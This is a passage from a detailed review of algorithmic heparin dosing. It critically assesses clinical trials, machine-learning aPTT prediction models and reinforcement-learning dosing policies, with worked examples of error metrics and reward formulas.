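The 42% is more informative than the six-hour figure, which mostly reflects the starting dose. Patients who had already reached the target had received a dose that worked at least once, yet they were still out of range more often than in it. Some of this could be noise in the bedside test, and a 20-second target range is narrow. But it suggests that a patient's response to heparin keeps changing, which no formula for the starting dose can correct.

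In PARAGON-A, doctors did not choose the heparin doses for any group of patients, so the trial cannot show whether the computer did better or worse than they would have. The computer's commands may also have come from a fixed table instead of a model refitted to each patient. The trial is therefore weak evidence against Bayesian dosing. It does provide strong evidence that strictly following an algorithm does not guarantee control of anticoagulation.

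There was a hint that better control improves outcomes. Deaths and heart attacks within 30 days tended to be more common the longer patients took to reach the target (p = 0.08), and less common in those who reached it within eight hours (p = 0.10). Neither trend was statistically significant, and 30-day mortality was similar regardless of when patients reached the target. As in the observational studies described earlier, the trends could also arise because sicker patients are harder to control.

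### Faster feedback during heart procedures

Calculated dosing has done better where staff can measure its effect within minutes. Kalscheur, Martini and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an adaptive, rule-based dosing algorithm to maintain therapeutic anticoagulation*, tested the program Digital Intern during heart ablation at the University of Wisconsin. It calculates the first bolus from the patient's weight, baseline activated clotting time and usual anticoagulant. It scales later doses according to how much earlier ones changed the clotting time. Nurses measured clotting time every 10 to 15 minutes at first. Staff followed 98.8% of the program's bolus recommendations.

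| | 50 earlier cases | 139 cases with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach 300 seconds | 33.3 min | 17.6 min |
| Any result below 300 seconds while working in the left atrium | 54% | 19% |
| Any result above 400 seconds | 20% | 5% |

Low and high results both became less common, while the average total of bolus heparin hardly changed. The program seems to have distributed the heparin better among patients, which PARAGON-A's computer failed to do. The frequent tests probably explain much of the difference, because they let the program correct a bad estimate within minutes.

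There are other explanations, though. Before Wisconsin adopted the program, dosing varied from doctor to doctor, and a written protocol alone had improved control in the ablation study described earlier. The comparison was not randomized, and the authors include staff of the company that developed the software, although others collected and analyzed the data. Each group had one complication. Nurses also repeated any test that looked wrong, and Kalscheur and colleagues insist that the program needs this human check.

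*Heparin Dose-Response Curve for Heparin Dose Determination During Cardiopulmonary Bypass* (2026), a randomized trial from India, had less favorable results. It enrolled 72 children under 14 who needed a heart-lung machine. Half received the standard 400 units of heparin per kilogram. The others received a test dose of 100 units per kilogram, and staff used the response to calculate how much more each child needed. For example, if the test dose raised the clotting time from 120 to 240 seconds, extrapolating in a straight line would give a full dose of 300 units per kilogram for the 480-second target.

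The calculated dose reached the target at the first attempt in 26 of 36 children, compared with 30 of 36 on the standard dose. The trial was designed to show that the calculation was no worse, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 30 percentage points worse to 8 better. The calculated-dose group received much less heparin (260 against 420 units per kilogram), lost less blood in 24 hours (5.2 against 6.5 milliliters per kilogram) and needed smaller transfusions. Whether these benefits outweigh the missed targets depends on how much the targets matter, and *Comparison of Blood Concentration and Weight-Based Heparin and Protamine Dosing Strategies* notes that the guideline target of 400 to 480 seconds does not come from clinical trials.

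Researchers have also used a model of heparin clearance to decide how much protamine to give after surgery. In *Optimal protamine dosing after cardiopulmonary bypass*, Burt, Arrowsmith and Villar randomized 228 patients to a protamine dose set by the model or by a fixed ratio to the heparin dose. Patients dosed by the model received less protamine and had better results on a clotting test, but the trial found no difference in blood loss through the chest drains or in red cell transfusion. All the patients were at low risk, so sicker patients might still benefit.

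### Calculating a better starting dose

The trial at Inova, a hospital group in Virginia, tests a simpler idea for ordinary infusions. A formula sets the starting rate, and staff then use the hospital's existing table. For patients with venous clots or mechanical heart valves, the formula is:

units per hour = 1,004.8 − 163.5 (if female) − 4.8 × age + 14.6 × weight in kilograms − 19.3 × body mass index

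Kidney function appears in the trial's summary but not in the formula. A 60-year-old man who weighs 80 kilograms and has a body mass index of 26 would start at 1,383 units an hour, close to the usual 1,440. An 80-year-old woman of the same weight with a body mass index of 32 would start at 1,008, which is 30% below the usual rate.

The formula has an R² of 0.48, so it accounts for about half of the variation between patients in the data used to derive it. But its typical error is only 28% smaller than if every patient were given the same rate, and ordinary weight-based dosing already achieves some of that reduction. A second formula, for patients on the low-intensity protocol, has a lower R² of 0.31.

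All 145 patients receive the calculated dose, and the investigators will compare them with past patients. The main outcome is the share who have at least one anti-Xa result in range six hours or more after the last change. Patients who reach the range late or soon leave it still count. The trial excludes patients on ECMO. It began in September 2023, and Inova expects to finish in May 2027.

One recent randomized trial in intensive care tested preventive injections of enoxaparin instead of infused heparin. *Personalised approach to venous thromboembolism prophylaxis in heavier critically ill patients (PROSPER)* assigned 17 patients who weighed at least 100 kilograms to an algorithm and 33 to a standard dose. The algorithm set the first dose by weight and adjusted it using anti-Xa results. The investigators wanted at least 95% of settled peak levels in the algorithm group to be no higher than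 0.6 units per milliliter. In that group, 15 of 17 (88%) met this limit, compared with all 15 in the standard group. With only 17 results, a single high level would have put the algorithm group below 95%, so the finding supports running a larger trial more than it shows whether the algorithm works.

### No trial of machine learning

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have used a machine-learning model to guide patients' heparin doses. The systematic review that the NHS summarizes found no impact analyses, which test whether using a model changes care or outcomes. The Queensland team's planned silent trial would not affect treatment. Ali and Fischer, whose model predicts the aPTT after a change in the infusion, list prospective testing as future work. The programs that calculated patients' doses in these trials all used simpler rules or equations.

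## Machine-learning models that predict a patient's response

Machine-learning software finds patterns in thousands of past cases, each recording what staff knew about a patient, how much heparin the patient received and what the next blood test showed. This approach is attractive because age, kidney function and inflammation all affect the response to heparin, and developers do not have to specify how. But a model can learn only from what the records contain, and its developers make many decisions before training begins.

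### From records to a forecast

Developers first choose which patients' data to use. Ghassemi, Richter and colleagues (2014), in *A data-driven approach to optimized medication dosing*, began with 4,779 adults who had received heparin in intensive care in Boston. They excluded patients who had no aPTT measurement four to eight hours after the infusion began, had missing data or had been transferred from another hospital, leaving 1,511.

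Clinicians cannot apply some studies' exclusion criteria at the bedside. *Predicting Therapeutic Response to Unfractionated Heparin Therapy* (Abdel-Hafez, Scott and colleagues, 2022) included only patients whose infusion lasted more than 48 hours, which nobody can know at the start. The criterion also excludes patients who stop earlier because of bleeding, and their data are among the most important for training a safe model.

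Developers have to fill gaps in the records. Boie, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Model for Predicting Activated Partial Thromboplastin Time*, studied 5,926 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The patient had no bilirubin test in 43% of admissions, and no test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in 30%. The researchers carried earlier results forward, including pre-infusion results up to seven days old. Where there was no earlier result, they used the average of the training patients. They also marked which values were real measurements in the model's input, because the absence of a test can be informative.

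Values filled in for missing or outdated data can distort a model's predictions. If the baseline aPTT was missing or more than a day old, Abdel-Hafez and colleagues set it to 30 seconds, a normal value. This is reasonable for most patients, but if liver failure has raised a patient's true baseline to 50 seconds, the model may count the extra 20 seconds as an effect of heparin. They replaced a missing weight with the average for people of the same age group, sex and marital status, so a patient who weighs 130 kilograms could be entered at about 90.

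A model can predict a value, such as an aPTT of 72 seconds, or a category (below, within or above the therapeutic range). Categories are easy to read, but they depend on one hospital's range and don't distinguish 59 seconds from 35 if that range starts at 60. A predicted value can be compared with any range.

Researchers usually score predicted values by mean absolute error, the average size of the errors. They may also report root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. If three predictions are off by 5, 5 and 50 seconds, the mean absolute error is 20 seconds and the root mean square error is about 29 seconds.

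When a model predicts categories, accuracy is the share of all results it classifies correctly, and recall is the share of results in a given category that it correctly identifies. Accuracy can be misleading. If 80% of results are low, a model that always predicts "low" is 80% accurate, but its recall averaged over the three categories is 33%. Another common score, the area under the curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

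### From a forecast to a dose

A forecast is not yet advice. To get a recommendation, the software runs the model repeatedly for the same patient, changing only the dose, and keeps the dose with the best forecast. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Clinical Prediction Model to Predict Heparin Treatment Outcomes*, define the recommendation as:

recommended dose = the candidate dose with the highest predicted probability of a result in range

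With invented figures, the search might produce this for one patient:

| Infusion rate | Below range | In range | Above range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 units/h | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 1,400 units/h | 28% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,600 units/h | 15% | 45% | 40% |

The formula gives a rate of 1,400 units an hour. Like the symmetric scores described earlier, it counts a result that is too high the same as one that is too low. It would therefore still give 1,400 for a patient at high risk of bleeding, even though 1,200 cuts the chance of a high result from 22% to 8%. Ghassemi and colleagues suggested an online calculator that would show doctors all three probabilities for any starting rate, so that they could choose the rate themselves.

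The Queensland model predicts seconds instead of categories, so its search, described earlier, looks for a forecast close to 85 seconds.

Either kind of search depends on the model correctly predicting the effects of doses the patient did not receive. Doctors chose past doses partly according to how ill each patient was, so a model can forecast results well and still be wrong about what a different dose would do.

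### Models before 2025

The 2014 Boston model combined two fairly simple statistical formulas, one for the chance of a low aPTT and one for the chance of a high one. It scored 0.48 at sorting patients into low, in-range and high aPTT, compared with 0.42 for a model that used weight alone and about 0.17 for guessing. More complex methods did worse on patients held back for testing. The records lacked the bolus dose for most patients, so the main model left it out.

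Su, Liu and colleagues (2020), at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, reported much better results. In *Toward Optimal Heparin Dosing by Comparing Multiple Machine Learning Methods*, they used American intensive care records and reported that a small neural network classified 86% to 88% of results correctly. They had selected equal numbers of low, in-range and high results, although about half or more of the real results were low. In the smallest of their three datasets, they copied some of the 78 high results to bring the number to 120. They seem to have done this before setting test cases aside, so the network may have been trained on some of those cases.

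Li and colleagues reported 89% accuracy on MIMIC records and 93% on records from their own hospital in Beijing. They trained a separate network for each dataset, with a therapeutic range of 60 to 100 seconds for MIMIC and 35 to 45 seconds for Beijing, so neither network was tested on patients from a hospital it hadn't been trained on.

The researchers also tested the dose advice, but only its direction. For patients whose aPTT had been too low, they counted the advice as reasonable if it was higher than the dose actually given. It met this standard for 72% of such patients in MIMIC and 65% in Beijing. Choosing the direction at random would meet it about half the time, and any increase would count as reasonable, even tripling the dose. The researchers acknowledge that a recommended increase might push the patient's aPTT above the target range.

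Boie and colleagues retrained the Boston model and both Peking Union designs on the Berlin patients. All three had an accuracy of 82% to 84%, but their average recall was only 34% to 36%, barely above the 33% that a model would get by putting every patient in one category. Most Berlin patients had low results, so the models could be right most of the time without identifying the others. The Berlin team's own network, which processes measurements in time order, had an average recall of 40%, but it predicted that some results would be below 75 seconds when they were above 150.

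This task was harder than the original ones. The Berlin models predicted the aPTT about 24 hours after the infusion started, using only the first 12 hours of data, whereas Su and colleagues predicted a result four to six hours after the first dose. Even so, the drop in accuracy is large enough to cast doubt on how widely the earlier figures apply.

Abdel-Hafez and colleagues developed the predecessor of the current Queensland model using data from general medical and surgical patients, excluding those in intensive care. Its mean absolute error was 24.6 seconds. A companion model that classified results as low, in range or high identified 88% of low results and 51% of high ones, but only 10% of those in range. It would therefore be a poor basis for finding the dose most likely to give an in-range result.

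The systematic review mentioned earlier appeared in 2021, before the Berlin and Queensland papers. It covered eight studies, three of them in dialysis patients. According to the NHS summary, the studies were low in quality and poorly reported, and they lacked external validation.

### Recent models that predict a category

*Analysis of aPTT predictors after unfractionated heparin administration in intensive care units* (2025) describes models built from the records of six Japanese hospitals. The researchers used data on 837 first infusions and 3,672 later ones, and counted an aPTT of 40 to 80 seconds as therapeutic. Their best model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), had an area under the curve of 0.71 for first infusions and 0.73 for later ones. It classified 55% of results correctly for first infusions and 68% for later ones, but its average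 recall was 46% and 42%, so it missed many of the low and high results that a dosing tool is meant to prevent.

For first infusions, logistic regression had the higher average recall, 48% against 46%. This contradicts the paper's claim that logistic regression did worse on every measure, which is its justification for using much more complex methods. Adding 24 hours of hourly vital signs and urine output did not improve the best model.

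One of the model's most useful inputs was the average amount of heparin given from the start of the infusion up to the blood test being predicted, which could be 24 hours later. Old records include this figure, but clinicians at the bedside can know it in advance only if nobody changes the infusion before the test. The model may therefore do worse in practice than it did in the study.

Delange, Bouzillé and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-factor Xa during unfractionated heparin therapy in critically ill patients*, predicted the anti-Xa level instead, using the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7. Their random forest, built at Rennes University Hospital in France, had an area under the curve of 0.80, a sensitivity (recall) of 56%, and a specificity (the share of other results it correctly ruled out) of 82%.

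The French result is somewhat better than the Japanese one, but the two studies predicted the results of different tests in different patients. The French data cover 3,790 intervals between tests from only 211 patients, about 18 each, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of intervals from separate patients would.

The French model's inputs include bilirubin. A high bilirubin can make the anti-Xa result falsely low. If a model learned to predict that false result accurately, a dose search based on its predictions would give too much heparin.

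### What a 24-second miss means

Masood and colleagues trained the current Queensland model on 3,779 aPTT results collected between 2017 and 2024. On 185 results from the first half of 2025, its mean absolute error was 24.4 seconds, almost the same as its predecessor's.

If a model forecasts a clotting time of 85 seconds for a patient whose therapeutic range is 60 to 100, an average error of 24 seconds would put the real result at 61 or 109. A result of 61 is barely in range and would normally require no dose change, while 109 is too high and would require less heparin.

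If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a mean absolute error of 24.4 seconds, their standard deviation is about 31 seconds. A patient with a forecast of 85 seconds then has a 48% chance of a result between 60 and 100, a 31% chance of one above and a 21% chance of one below. Aiming at 80, the middle of the range, would raise the chance of a result in that range by less than one percentage point because, as in PARAGON-A, the results are too spread out.

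The error was smaller, 14.3 seconds, for results that turned out to be in range. This is little help at the bedside, because nobody knows in advance which results will be in range. The smaller error also implies that the error was well above 24 seconds for out-of-range results, which matter most for safety.

An inaccurate model might still improve on current practice. The forerunner used a range of 70 to 100 seconds. By the same bell-curve calculation, forecasts of 85 seconds, the midpoint, would put 38% of patients in that range. Abdel-Hafez and colleagues found that as few as 23% of local patients reached it. The model could therefore help if its forecasts are equally good for doses that doctors did not choose, but this is unproven. Its advice is only mildly encouraging, since 60% of the boluses it recommended for patients with low results were larger than those given.

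### Smaller errors and fewer inputs

*Personalized prediction of aPTT responses to unfractionated heparin for ICU patients* describes a much larger project, presented to European cardiologists in January 2026. The researchers trained their software on four international databases and tested it on two others, with more than 68,000 observations in each group.

The researchers built separate models for low and high heparin doses because the body clears the drug differently at different doses. The best cutoff between low and high doses varies between patients, so they labeled each observation with the model that had predicted it better, then trained a third model to make that choice for new patients. In the test databases, the mean absolute error was 8.2 seconds for the larger group, which contained about 90% of the observations, and 9.4 seconds for the rest.

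If a forecast of 85 seconds is off by 8, the actual result is 77 or 93, both comfortably within 60 to 100. But much of the improvement over the Queensland model comes from differences between the patients. Results in the larger European group varied so little that forecasting the average for everyone would have given a root mean square error of about 16 seconds, which the model reduced to 11.5. For the 2022 Queensland model, the corresponding figures are about 39 and 31. The European model therefore removed 29% of the error and the Queensland model 20%, so they differ much less by this measure than by their misses of 8 and 24 seconds.

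The European software predicts the next aPTT from the previous one after a change in the infusion, whereas the 2022 Queensland model predicted the first result after a new bolus, when staff know much less about how the patient responds to heparin.

The researchers started with 64 variables and kept four: the infusion rates before and after the change, the previous aPTT and timing. The previous aPTT and the heparin dose were also the most informative variables in the Japanese study. A nomogram already uses the latest aPTT and the current rate. The other data in electronic records have so far added less than one might expect, perhaps because hospitals do not routinely measure the factors that would explain the remaining variation, such as the proteins that bind heparin.

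A model with only four inputs is easier to install, since pumps and laboratories record all of them. However, the researchers excluded entries with missing values and tests taken less than 4 or more than 24 hours after a dose change, so the model's accuracy on messier records is unknown.

### An error of under two seconds

*Development and validation of a deep learning model to predict heparin response* (August 2026), from another Peking Union team, reports the lowest error, a mean absolute error of 1.9 seconds. The team trained a recurrent network, like the one from Berlin, on the records of 599 intensive care patients with clots in the deep veins and tested it on another 197. The model predicted each aPTT from data recorded between 12 and two hours before the test.

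The hospital's therapeutic range is only 35 to 45 seconds, much lower and narrower than most ranges described so far. Many patients' results probably changed little from one test to the next. The most influential input was the distance between the latest aPTT and 45 seconds, which is the latest aPTT in another form. The paper shows that the network beat linear regression and a tree-based method, but does not compare it with the simplest forecast, that the next result will equal the last one. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the network's accuracy comes from having learned how heparin affects aPTT.

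The root mean square error was 4.7 seconds, or 2.5 times the mean absolute error, compared with about 1.25 times for normally distributed errors. Most forecasts were therefore very close, and a minority were far off.

The researchers also capped aPTT values at 100 seconds. If a patient's real result was 180 and the model predicted 95, the recorded error was 5 seconds instead of 85. The cap keeps a few extreme results from dominating training, but it also means the published error doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes a moderately high result from a dangerous one.

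When the researchers sorted the forecasts into categories, the model correctly placed 82% of low results, 69% of in-range results and 68% of high ones. The paper suggests that the model misclassified about a third of high results because they were scarce in the data and because staff often respond to them abruptly, for instance by pausing the infusion, which makes the next values harder to predict.

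Another analysis in the paper gives a more favourable result, classing 95% of 10,230 predictions as low risk. A prediction was high risk if it placed an out-of-range result inside the range, and medium risk if it did the reverse. Everything else counted as low risk, including arguably the worst mistake, predicting a high result for a patient whose aPTT was too low.

The two analyses are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports 150 medium-risk errors. If these were the 31% of in-range results that the model put in the wrong category, about 485 of the 10,230 results, or 5%, were in range. In the earlier study by Li and colleagues, 49% of patients at the same hospital were in range. The analyses may have used different sets of records. Until someone explains the difference, the category results are the safer guide because they show directly how often the model missed a high or low aPTT.

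### Accuracy at a new hospital

The same team tested its network on 514 patients from MIMIC. With the same two-hour gap before the blood test, the mean absolute error more than quadrupled, from 1.9 to 8.1 seconds, though the paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest.

The error rose partly because aPTT results varied more in Boston, which made them harder to predict. Judging from the published figures, their standard deviation was about 33 seconds there and 20 in Beijing. Relative to each city's standard deviation, the root mean square error still doubled, from 23% in Beijing to 46% in Boston.

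Whether an error of 8 seconds is acceptable depends on the target range. If the forecast is 80 seconds and the range is 60 to 100, the real result would still be within the range. If the forecast is 40 seconds and the range is 35 to 45, the real result would be 32 or 48, both outside it. A hospital with Beijing's narrow range could not safely base doses on forecasts with Boston's error.

The Boston patients weighed 89 kilograms on average, compared with 69 in the Beijing training group, and received heparin at much higher rates. Half of the Beijing group had had surgery, compared with 9% of the Boston patients. The researchers also point to differences in laboratory tests, dosing protocols and monitoring schedules.

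A model's accuracy does not always fall at a new hospital. The 2022 Queensland model had a root mean square error of 31.4 seconds at the four hospitals that supplied its training data and 30.5 seconds at a fifth, Gold Coast. But Gold Coast is in the same state and stored its records in the same structure, and the model's errors were already large at the first four hospitals, which left less room for accuracy to fall. Masood and colleagues plan to test the new Queensland model at Gold Coast too, but success there would not show that it works in other countries.

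Hospitals can retrain a model on their own records to adapt it to their patients. Li and colleagues found that their design transferred smoothly to a new dataset after retraining. But a retrained model is in effect a new one, so the accuracy measured at the first hospital no longer applies to it. Each hospital would need enough records from its own patients to both retrain and test the model.

### The claim of better guidance in 70% of cases

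According to *Development and validation of a deep learning model to predict heparin response*, the network could improve on doctors' management in about 70% of cases. The researchers took out-of-range aPTT results that the model had predicted and checked what staff had done with the infusion between the prediction and the result.

Staff had left the dose unchanged in 59.6% of these cases, moved it in the wrong direction in 11.8% (for example, by lowering the rate before a low result), and moved it in the right direction in 28.5%. The claim comes from adding the first two figures, which total 71.4%. Nobody compared a dose recommended by the model with the dose a doctor chose, or used the forecasts to treat patients.

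An unchanged dose may have been correct. The staff never saw the forecast, so if the latest aPTT was 43 seconds, a nurse following a protocol with a range of 35 to 45 seconds would correctly make no change, even if the next result was 47. Staff may also have adjusted the infusion an hour earlier and been waiting for the effect, or a doctor may have accepted a slightly low result in a patient at risk of bleeding. Even a change that moves the aPTT further from the range can be right, such as stopping heparin before an operation when the aPTT is already about to fall below the range.

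The selection of cases also makes the doctors look worse. Only results outside the range qualified, which excluded cases where staff changed the dose in time and brought the next result into range. It also excluded false alarms. The model wrongly predicted that 31% of in-range results would be outside the range, and a doctor who followed those forecasts might have replaced a good dose with a worse one.

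One finding does favor the model. After a dose change in the wrong direction, the aPTT moved by an average of 7.7 seconds between the forecast and the result, compared with 2.7 seconds after a change in the right direction. That is roughly the pattern to expect if the forecasts were often right about which way a patient's aPTT was heading. It doesn't show that acting on them would have brought the patient into range, since even the patients whose dose was changed in the right direction ended up outside it.

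### The case for early warning

The Peking Union researchers present their network as a warning system. On average, it identified low aPTT results 6.1 hours ahead and high ones 5.5 hours ahead, which is about the usual interval between blood tests. With such a warning, staff could repeat the test sooner, monitor the patient more often or consider changing the dose before the aPTT leaves the target range.

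The forecasts stayed accurate at the home hospital, with a mean absolute error of 2.1 seconds when the model's data ended eight hours before the test and 3.9 seconds when they ended ten hours before.

The researchers acknowledge that their study used only past records from two large academic hospitals. They do not know how the network would perform in community hospitals or in patients with heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. The network predicts a laboratory result, not bleeding or clots, and its inner calculations are largely opaque. The researchers tested it with only one narrow range, and they call for testing on new patients before hospitals adopt it widely.

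Ordering an earlier blood test is the easiest of the suggested uses to defend on present evidence. If the forecast is wrong, the patient loses a small amount of blood, and staff will see the error in the new result before anyone changes the infusion. Changing the dose on the forecast alone would save time when the model is right, but a false alarm could push a well-controlled patient out of range, and staff might not find out until the next test.

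## Dosing policies learned by reinforcement learning

The machine-learning models described so far forecast a blood result, and a person or a separate search then chooses the dose. Reinforcement learning instead produces a dosing rule, called a policy, by scoring what followed each dose in past treatments. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) compare a policy to a clinical protocol. A nomogram is in effect a very small policy, with one row for each range of blood results.

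### State, action and long-run value

Researchers divide treatment into steps, usually one hour long. The state is the software's record of the patient at that step, such as the latest aPTT, the infusion rate and the patient's weight. The action is the dose for the next hour. The reward is a number that scores the result, for example +1 if the aPTT is in range and −1 if it is not. The long-run value of an action, written Q, is the total reward expected if the patient gets that dose now and the best available dose at every later step.

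Nobody knows these values at the start. In Q-learning, the method behind several heparin policies, the software starts with guesses and corrects them using one recorded step after another. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* gives the correction as:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- s is the patient's state and a is the dose given.
- r is the reward that followed.
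- s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value currently estimated for any dose in it.
- γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- α (alpha) sets how far a single record can move the estimate.

Suppose a patient's aPTT is 50 seconds and staff raise the infusion slightly. An hour later the aPTT is still too low, so r is −1. The current estimate for that dose is 2, and the best dose in the next state has an estimated value of 5. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (−1 + 4.95 − 2), or about 2.2. The estimate rises despite the negative reward because the dose led to a state with a high estimated value.

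The calculation assumes that the state contains everything in the patient's past that affects what happens next. For heparin, the state has to include recent doses, because a change made two hours ago is still taking effect.

A hypothetical patient illustrates how learning a dosing policy differs from predicting the next aPTT result. The table gives the patient's aPTT after two possible dose increases. Each result within the target range of 60 to 100 seconds gains one point, and each result outside it loses one.

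| | Hour 6 | Hour 12 | Hour 18 | Hour 24 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large increase | 80 s | 115 s | 45 s | 75 s | 0 |
| Small increase | 55 s | 70 s | 78 s | 80 s | 2 |

A policy trained on the total would choose the small increase over the large one, which gives the best next result but overshoots and then leads to an overcorrection. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* deliberately treats heparin dosing as a single decision, scored by the aPTT six hours after the infusion starts. This is much easier to learn from records, but it ignores everything after the first test.

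Learning the long-run value is harder partly because test results are scarce. *A DDPG Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance in the ICU*, a set of slides on a heparin policy, notes that the dose can change every hour while an aPTT result may arrive only every four hours. The software then has to determine which of several doses produced the result.

### What the usual reward measures

The standard reward for heparin comes from a 2016 paper by Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford, *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*. Its therapeutic range is 60 to 100 seconds:

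reward = 2 ÷ (1 + e^−(aPTT − 60)) − 2 ÷ (1 + e^−(aPTT − 100)) − 1

| aPTT | Reward |
|---|---|
| 50 s | −0.9999 |
| 80 s | 1.0000 |
| 110 s | −0.9999 |
| 180 s | −1.0000 |

The formula gives almost the same reward for a slight overdose as for a dangerous one. An aPTT of 110 seconds is just above the range, and 180 seconds would make most clinicians stop the pump, but their rewards differ by less than 0.0001. The formula also gives the same reward for an underdose and an overdose that are equally far from the range, such as 50 and 110 seconds. Almost all the change in reward happens within a few seconds of each limit. A patient at 58 seconds scores −0.76 and one at 62 scores +0.76, although the four-second difference could be noise in the test.

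This suits the stated aim of maximizing the share of time in range. Adding up rewards over time also partly distinguishes an aPTT of 180 seconds from one of 110, because a patient at 180 usually takes longer to return to range and so accumulates more penalties. If the heparin half-life is an hour and the patient's baseline aPTT is 30 seconds, stopping the pump brings 110 seconds below 100 in about 10 minutes and 180 seconds in a little over an hour. The policy would therefore treat the dangerous value of 180 as roughly one extra hour out of range, no worse than an hour at 50 seconds. Even that difference can disappear if the records carry each aPTT forward until the next test.

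*A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance* (Lin, Stanley and colleagues, 2018) partly solves the problem with a gentler reward curve. It used this curve for patients at Emory University in Atlanta, whose doctors monitored heparin by its level in the blood. With a target of 0.3 to 0.5, a level of 0.4 scores 0.42, 0.6 scores −0.06 and 1.0 scores −0.49, so a large overdose now scores worse than a small one. But a level of 0.2 also scores −0.06, so the curve still penalizes errors above and below the target equally.

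### What a reward based on bleeding and clotting would need

The laboratory target is only a substitute for what matters to patients, so the obvious alternative is to penalize the harms directly:

reward = −(bleeding weight × major bleed) − (clotting weight × new clot)

No heparin study provides the two weights, so someone would have to choose them. The records would also need to include the time of each bleed and clot, since a bleed that began before a dose change should not count against that change.

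Even then, there would be few events to learn from. One of the datasets described below has 1,911 hospital admissions. If one patient in ten had a major bleed, as in the study by Halawi and colleagues, and each was treated for 36 hours, there would be about 190 bleeds among 69,000 hourly decisions. Developers can add smaller, more frequent rewards to speed up learning, but these can change which policy comes out best. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a form that avoids this:

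extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ (phi) is any score of the patient's state, such as the negative of the estimated bleeding risk. The usual aPTT reward does not have this form, so adding it to a bleeding penalty could change which policy is best.

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) combines frequent and rare rewards in a policy that adjusts oxygen and blood flow for children on ECMO. Each hour, the policy gains or loses points as blood pressure, oxygen and other measurements move toward or away from ranges that doctors set. It loses another 5 to 10 points for a new or persistent brain injury. A heparin policy could combine hourly test results with bleeds and clots in the same way, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

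The hardest problem is that outcomes also reflect how sick patients were before treatment. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for choosing anticlotting drugs on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. With a reward based on disability three months later and a penalty for early worsening, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002), where the full range of the disability score counts as one point. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment, and based the reward only on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage shrank to 0.0025 points (p = 0.29).

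The same mistake can occur with heparin records. Doctors give less heparin to patients they expect to bleed, so a policy trained to reduce bleeding could learn that low doses cause it. Rhee's correction can reveal this error, but it does not prove that any remaining gain comes from the treatment. It also works only if the records show how likely each patient was to bleed.

A reward that penalizes bad test results can also fail if the policy decides when to take blood, because the policy could avoid the penalty by testing less often. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns of this problem with tests that track infection.

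### The first heparin policies

Nemati and colleagues developed their policy using the first 48 hours of treatment for 4,470 patients in MIMIC II, an early version of the Boston database, and kept a fifth of the patients for testing. Since no set of measurements fully describes a patient's condition, the software used everything measured so far to estimate, each hour, the probability that the patient was in each of a few hidden states. A small neural network then estimated the long-run value of each of six dose bands. The researchers trained both parts together because feeding raw laboratory values into the learner had worked poorly.

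Nemati and colleagues then compared the policy's recommendations with the doses that test patients had received. The average total reward across all patients was negative. Patients whose doses stayed closest to the recommendations had a positive average after a few adjustments. In one example, a patient had too much heparin until staff stopped the pump at hour 15, and too little by hour 22. The policy would have started slightly above the average dose and then settled at the average. Nobody can know how that patient would have responded to those doses. They call the example illustrative because the records do not show why doctors chose their doses.

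Two years later, Lin and colleagues replaced the six bands with a continuous dose. One network, the actor, outputs a dose, and a second, the critic, estimates its long-run value. Training shifts the actor toward doses with higher estimated values. The researchers used data from 2,598 patients from MIMIC and 2,310 from Emory.

In diagnosis codes from Emory, patients who received less heparin than the policy advised had more clots, and those who received more had more bleeding, after adjustment for age, weight, organ failure and earlier clots or bleeds. That pattern could appear around any sensible reference dose, so it is weak evidence that the policy's gains are real.

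With continuous dosing, the policy's recommendations changed smoothly, and it could not advise the abrupt stop that hospital protocols require after an overdose. Lin and colleagues suspected that the reward was the cause and suggested a larger penalty for overdosing patients at risk of bleeding. A separate rule that stops the pump above a fixed limit would be simpler and easier to check.

He and Mintz (2023) argued in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* that policies learned purely from records are hard to inspect, sensitive to missing data and too general, because they apply the same rules to every patient. Their method is closer to the dose-calculating programs of the 1990s. It starts with equations for how the body clears heparin, including the way clearance slows at high levels, and fits them to each patient's aPTT results. Because a few results fit many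 explanations, the software keeps several models of the patient and calculates how likely each one is. It then plans a series of doses intended to keep the aPTT in a safe range across those models, and repeats the process when the next result arrives.

In a simulation of 25 patients, the method kept the aPTT in range for 87.7% of the treatment time, compared with 55.6% for a weight-based protocol. He and Mintz also proved that the doses approach the best possible ones as test results accumulate. But testing every six hours gives only four results a day, and the proof assumes that the equations describe the patient correctly. The equations use fixed values for each person, whereas the PARAGON-A results suggested that a patient's response keeps changing. Clinicians can check more of this design than of the others covered here, because they can see its clearance estimate and judge whether it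 is plausible.

### Why rare doses look too good

A policy learned from records relies on estimated values, because training does not involve giving patients new doses and observing the results. The estimates are least accurate for doses that doctors seldom gave.

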